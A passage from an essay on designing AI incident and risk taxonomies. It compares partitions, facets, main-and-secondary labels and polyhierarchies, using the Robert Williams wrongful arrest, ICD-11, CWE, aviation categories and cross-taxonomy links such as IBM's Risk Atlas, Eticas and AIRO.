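| Subtotals that add up to the total | One per item, or shares that add up to 100% | A rule for items that fit several categories |
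| Total number of incidents | Overlap allowed | One identification number per incident |
| Total financial loss | Overlap allowed | One entry per loss |
| Chance of at least one harm | Overlap allowed | An estimate of how often the risks occur together |
| Worst result | Overlap allowed | The same tests for each system |
| Comparison of scores between categories | Overlap allowed | A list of the prompts that categories share |
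| One test procedure per risk | Overlap allowed between risks | A rule for when to split or merge tests |

Only the subtotals need a partition, and it only has to divide the recorded items, not everything the definitions could cover. A bank needs such a partition, as does anyone making a pie chart. In the other rows, people mainly need to keep track of which items are the same.

Single-path categories don't remove the need to track duplicate entries. The larger version of *BeaverTails* contains 333,963 annotated pairs, but only 99,734 of them are distinct. Counting every entry as a different pair would inflate the total by more than a factor of three, even if each entry had only one label. The duplicate entries in the MIT Repository cause the same problem.

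An incident can have several labels and still be counted once if the total is based on unique incident numbers rather than labels. For example, the arrest of Robert Williams is Incident 74 in the AI Incident Database. It could appear there under false matches, overreliance and weak oversight, and a researcher who counted incident numbers would still count it once.

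## Designs that allow overlap and keep one main path

Counting incident numbers gives the right total for a whole database, but it doesn't show how to divide that total by cause. The arrest of Robert Williams would still appear in three slices of the pie chart. Designers who want to keep the overlaps and have a chart that adds up can record every category that fits an incident, then choose one for counting. They can do this with facets, a main label plus secondary ones, or a polyhierarchy with a simpler list derived from it.

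### The arrest under each design

With facets, the coder gives each question one answer. "Who caused it?" had two good answers in the Williams case, so a better set of questions asks about the software and the people separately:

| Question | Answer for the arrest |
|---|---|
| How did the system fail? | False match |
| How did the people using it fail? | Overreliance |
| How did their organisation fail? | Weak oversight |
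| What was the most serious harm? | Loss of liberty |

If coders may also answer "none", the answers to each question add up to the number of incidents. Researchers can count how often false matches and overreliance occur together, because these answer different questions. But the harm question allows only one answer, so Williams's distress is not recorded. The designer also has to pick one question for the official breakdown. If the designer picks the question about the system, every incident in which somebody misused working software will be counted under "none".

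A coder who uses main and secondary labels lists every category that fits, then applies a tie rule to pick the main one. Suppose the rule ranks software failures above human failures, and both above harms. The main label for the arrest is then "false match", and the secondary labels are overreliance, weak oversight, loss of liberty and distress. The counts for the main labels add up to the number of incidents, and a search for any of the five labels finds the case.

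A polyhierarchy lets a category have more than one parent, so overlap is recorded in the links between categories instead of in the labels on an incident. For example, the designer can link the narrow category "wrongful arrest on an unchecked match" to every broader category that contains it: false output, overreliance and loss of liberty. The designer then marks one of these links, such as the one to overreliance, for use in statistics. Software that follows only the marked links produces an ordinary tree.

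For each category c below the top, the designer chooses one parent, p(c), from the set of its parents, P(c). The result is a tree as long as there is only one top heading and no category is its own ancestor. Choosing different parents produces a different list from the same network. Ten categories with two parents each would allow 2^10 = 1,024 lists, though few would be useful.

The weakness of this design is that a category's parents must apply to every incident in it. Weak oversight can't be a parent of "wrongful arrest on an unchecked match", because another police force might have had a good policy that a detective ignored. The coder therefore needs a second code to record the weak oversight in Detroit.

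| Question about the arrest | Facets | Main and secondary labels | Polyhierarchy with a derived list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did overreliance contribute? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did weak oversight contribute? | Yes | Yes | Needs a second code |
| What harm did Williams suffer? | Loss of liberty | Loss of liberty and distress | Loss of liberty |
| Where does the case count in official totals? | Under the answer to the leading question | False match | Overreliance |
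| Do the official totals add up? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one code per incident |
| Which cause led to which harm? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The last row needs something like the causal pathways that Wisakanto and colleagues draw, whichever design the database uses.

### Colon cancer in ICD-11

Cancer of the colon is both a cancer and a disease of the digestive system. The *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) classifies such diseases using an underlying database, the Foundation, which holds every disease, injury and symptom and allows an entry to have several parents. WHO uses this database to build "tabular lists" for statistics, in which each category has one parent and the categories are mutually exclusive.

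WHO's main list puts colon cancer in the cancer chapter, so a death from it is counted under cancers and not under digestive diseases. Readers can still find it in the digestive chapter. The guide suggests showing such a category in black in its official place and in grey everywhere else. WHO gives tuberculosis meningitis as another example of an entry with two parents, since it is both an infection and a brain disease.

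In *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* (2022), Christopher Chute of Johns Hopkins University and Can Çelik of WHO describe how to make a list from the network. The makers of the list choose one parent for each entry and follow the resulting branches down to a limited depth. Software then adds residual categories such as "other specified", so that every case fits a category. These residual categories exist only in the list, not in the Foundation, because what "other" means depends on which diseases the list names.

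The same entry can have different parents in different lists. A list for dermatologists, for example, could put skin cancer under skin diseases while the main list keeps it under cancers. Each list would add up correctly, but anyone who added the main list's cancer total to the dermatology list's skin disease total would count skin cancer twice. WHO reduces this risk by keeping the same codes for individual entries in its specialty lists, so a statistician can move cases back to their place in the main list.

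Editors still need rules for choosing the parent, and WHO has several, in order of priority. Editors may move a category only if they can document a change in what is known about its cause or prevention. They then classify conditions mainly by cause, so viral hepatitis belongs with infections even though it damages the liver. Gastric ulcers have several possible causes, only some of them bacterial, so they stay in the digestive chapter. If a condition could still go in two places, it stays where earlier editions had it, which is why eye injuries are with other injuries.

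An AI taxonomy could borrow these rules, but they might not put the Williams case where someone who values traceability would want it. The arrest had three causes, so the nearest precedent is the gastric ulcer, and following it would put the arrest under loss of liberty. The rule about earlier editions doesn't help a new taxonomy, which has none. But once the designers have made a choice, a reluctance to move entries keeps figures comparable from year to year.

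ICD-11 also uses the other two designs. Coders can add extension codes to a disease code, for instance to give a cancer's location and stage, and these work much like facets. For a hospital stay, the practitioner records one main condition and lists others beside it. The main condition is the one that turned out to be the reason for admission, which the practitioner decides at the end of the stay. Editors who classify AI incidents could sensibly wait in the same way, since Anthropic's explanation of its models' breaches changed within weeks.

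Combining codes creates a new way to count things twice, because one coder might use a ready-made code for a disease while another builds the same meaning from parts. Chute and Çelik explain that each list comes with a table of such equivalents, which lets software replace the combination with the ready-made code. Other rules block meaningless combinations, so a coder can add only relevant parts of the body to stomach cancer.

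ICD-11 is good evidence that overlapping categories and additive statistics can coexist. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement improves decisions, because Chute and Çelik helped build it and present its advantages as beliefs rather than measured results. Building it also involved 19 advisory groups of at least a dozen experts each. ICD-11's developers had planned to give the Foundation's terms formal logical definitions as well, but had done so for just over 3,000 of about 70,000 concepts when Chute and Çelik wrote.

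### Software flaws and aircraft accidents

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software and hardware flaws maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is closer to AI in subject. It offers several views of the same entries, including one for researchers and one for software developers. An entry can have more than one parent within a view, and CWE marks one of them as primary. For example, a password written permanently into a program is both a weak credential and a setting that administrators can't control.

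Under CWE's guidance, analysts should choose the most specific entry they can for a vulnerability's root cause, not for the damage an attacker could do with it. When one flaw leads to another, CWE can record them in order as a chain. For example, an arithmetic error might produce a number that is too large, which might then make the program write past the end of its memory. This is the traceability that Kumar and colleagues wanted from DriveSafe, but it depends on analysts who can inspect the code, which an editor working from news reports usually can't do.

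Aviation investigators use a common set of occurrence categories from a joint team of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US-led group of government and industry, and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. One event can have several categories. If an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, investigators record both. For charts of fatal accidents, CAST gives each accident one principal category so that it is counted only once. Like many lists of AI risks, the scheme mixes causes, such as an engine failure, with events that follow from them, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. Allowing several categories makes this less of a problem because investigators can record both the cause and the result.

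### Links between separate taxonomies

WHO can decide where colon cancer goes because it alone controls the list. No one has that authority over the 74 or more AI risk taxonomies, so several projects connect them without changing their categories.

IBM's Risk Atlas is itself a single-path scheme. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) puts each risk in one of four categories according to where it originates: input, inference (when someone is using the model), output, or non-technical. Some of the assignments are odd. "Over- or under-reliance" is classed as an output risk, although it originates in how much a person trusts the system. Poor documentation of training data appears as an input risk and again, with a slightly different name and definition, as a non-technical one.

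The companion tool, Risk Atlas Nexus, makes these choices matter less by recording which risks in one taxonomy correspond to risks in another. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of entries and labelled links, to store several taxonomies, including the MIT Repository and lists from the US standards institute NIST and the security group OWASP. A company that has sorted its systems under one scheme can look up the equivalents in another without starting again. Each taxonomy keeps its own single path, and adding links doesn't change its totals.

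A link between two risks is less useful when its meaning is unclear. The Atlas's page on hallucination lists NIST's "Confabulation" and OWASP's "Overreliance" together as related risks. Confabulation is another name for hallucination, whereas overreliance occurs when a person relies on the false answer. A researcher who treated both links as equivalence would merge two causes that the Williams case shows should be kept separate. Bagehorn and colleagues present the Atlas without testing how accurate its links are.

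Galdon Clavell and colleagues link their Eticas taxonomy to 18 outside frameworks and label each link by how well the concepts match, using a standard vocabulary with five kinds of match. The next table lists four of these kinds and what each lets a user infer from a count of incidents. The fifth, "related", means only that the two concepts are connected in some way.

| Match | Eticas risk | Outside concept | What a count of the Eticas risk gives |
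|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Leaks of personal information | IBM's "revealing personal information in output" | The same count |
| Close | Worse outcomes for protected groups | "Discrimination" in a privacy vocabulary | A rough guide |
| Broad | Worse outcomes for protected groups | NIST's category for harmful bias and homogenization | A minimum, because the outside concept covers more |
| Narrow | Leaks of personal information | An EU AI Act provision on confidentiality attacks | A maximum, because the outside concept covers less |

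The entry on protected groups has ten links to eight frameworks: nine close, one broad and none exact. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoided "exact" partly because some frameworks list activities instead of harms. One of the close matches is a standard's instruction to carry out an impact assessment. "Close" seems too strong here, and "related" would have been more accurate, since an assessment isn't a kind of discrimination. Another close match is the EU's ban on social scoring, although Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe it elsewhere as a narrower provision.

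These labels matter most when someone follows links from one framework through a second to a third. Exact matches can be chained, because if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Close matches can't be chained this way, or conducting an impact assessment would count as a close match for discrimination through the entry on protected groups.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also leave some gaps open. They compared their taxonomy with NIST's twelve risk areas for generative AI and found that it covers seven directly and four partially, but does not cover intellectual property as such. They record that gap instead of adding a weak match, which is the right choice because a weak match would lead an auditor to think copyright was covered.

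A third approach describes the parts of a risk and how they connect. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents AIRO, an ontology (a formal set of concepts and relations that software can search), and VAIR, a vocabulary of 402 more specific terms to use with it. AIRO has separate concepts for a risk's source, its direct consequence, its impact on people or society, and the controls that might prevent it. In the Williams case, a coder could enter the dark photo and the detectives' trust in the match as sources, the wrongful arrest as the consequence, and lost liberty and distress as impacts.

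One of Golpayegani and colleagues' worked examples is much like the Detroit case. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate how likely a domestic violence victim is to be attacked again by the same person. Officers could raise a score that seemed too low, but according to an audit cited in the paper, officers mostly trusted the system despite warning signs. AIRO lets a coder record both the doubtful score and the officers' reliance on it.

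When an automated checker found that some classes in the ontologies were not declared disjoint, Golpayegani and colleagues left them that way because the classes can share members. This makes sense for causes and effects, since a false match is both the consequence of a bad photo and a source of the arrest. But software can't detect a contradictory entry unless someone has declared the classes disjoint, so a database that used AIRO should still declare "deliberate" and "accidental" disjoint when they describe one person's act.

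AIRO has no rule for choosing a main cause, so database developers who wanted additive totals would have to supply one. Golpayegani and colleagues tested the ontologies on one invented system and two real ones, which shows that the concepts can describe such cases but not that different coders would describe them the same way. Of 63 publications citing AIRO, 22 reused the ontology. IBM's Nexus draws on AIRO and includes the Eticas taxonomy, so the three efforts aren't independent evidence that linking works.

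### What the overlap costs

Each of these designs takes more work from coders than a single label does. With main and secondary labels, coders must judge whether each category fits and then choose the main one from those that do, so they can disagree at both stages. Language models reduce the work of producing the extra answers, but someone still has to check them.

A missing secondary label is harder to detect than a wrong main one, because a blank could mean that the risk was absent or that the coder stopped early. In the earlier example of 100 incidents, false output contributed to 60, overreliance to 40, and both to 25, which is about what chance would produce. Suppose false output is always the main label in shared cases, and coders remember to add overreliance in only 15 of the 25. The database will then show 30 incidents of overreliance, 15 of them shared with false output. Chance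 alone would produce 18, so the two failures will seem to occur together less often than expected. Requiring an explicit "no" for each category that doesn't apply, as CSET's form does for several types of harm, would largely prevent this, though it would take more work.

Facets have fewer drawbacks, but only if they are independent of each other. In the scheme by Slattery and colleagues, a risk under the subject heading for malicious actors is intentional almost by definition. Coding its intent separately adds little information, and the coder may contradict the heading by mistake. If an analyst then reports that malicious use is "strongly associated" with intent, the association reflects how the heading is defined. Designers can remove the overlap from the headings or have software reject impossible combinations, as ICD-11 does.

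Networks of categories also need maintenance. Eticas has retired one category, seven sub-groups and 25 subcategories, and keeps their old identifiers as redirects. Its entry on leaks of personal information now covers confidential business information too. A link from that entry to a rule about personal data may therefore no longer be exact, because the rule doesn't cover trade secrets. Auditors at Eticas review the links by hand, and an outside framework can change at any time. WHO updates the Foundation continuously but limits disruption by publishing changes to its shorter codes only every five years.

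Every design needs a rule for choosing the main path when more than one fits. Facets need a leading question, labels need a ranking, and a polyhierarchy needs a preferred parent. A polyhierarchy has the advantage that its editors settle most ties once per category, in public, while coders who choose a main label have to settle them for every incident.

### Readers who look only at the main path

People who favour a partition can object that few people will look at the secondary labels. Journalists will quote the main totals and managers will assign work by them, so most users of the database would get a partition anyway, despite the extra work of recording overlap. Health statistics give this objection some support, since the routine tables use only one cause of death even when the death certificate lists several.

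Readers who don't open the file would be no worse off than under a strict partition, which gives them only the main path. A police trainer who does open it can find the Williams case under overreliance even if its main label is "false match", and an editor who later decides that the tie rule was a mistake can apply a new one to the old records. If the database had stored only the main labels, the editor would have to read all the reports again to recover the others.

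This reply assumes that adding secondary labels doesn't make the main label worse. Coders may choose the main label less carefully if they know the runner-up will be recorded too. Secondary labels also take time that could be spent having a second person check the main one, and the maintainers of a small database might reasonably prefer that check.

Designers can also make the overlap easier to see. ICD-11 shows colon cancer as a grey entry under digestive diseases, so people looking there will find it, and an incident database could list arrests like Williams's under a second category in the same way. Where the database now gives one count for a category, it could give two, one for incidents in which the category was the main cause and one for incidents to which it contributed. In the example of 100 incidents, if the labels were complete and ties went to false output, the entry for overreliance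 would read "main cause in 15, contributed to 40".
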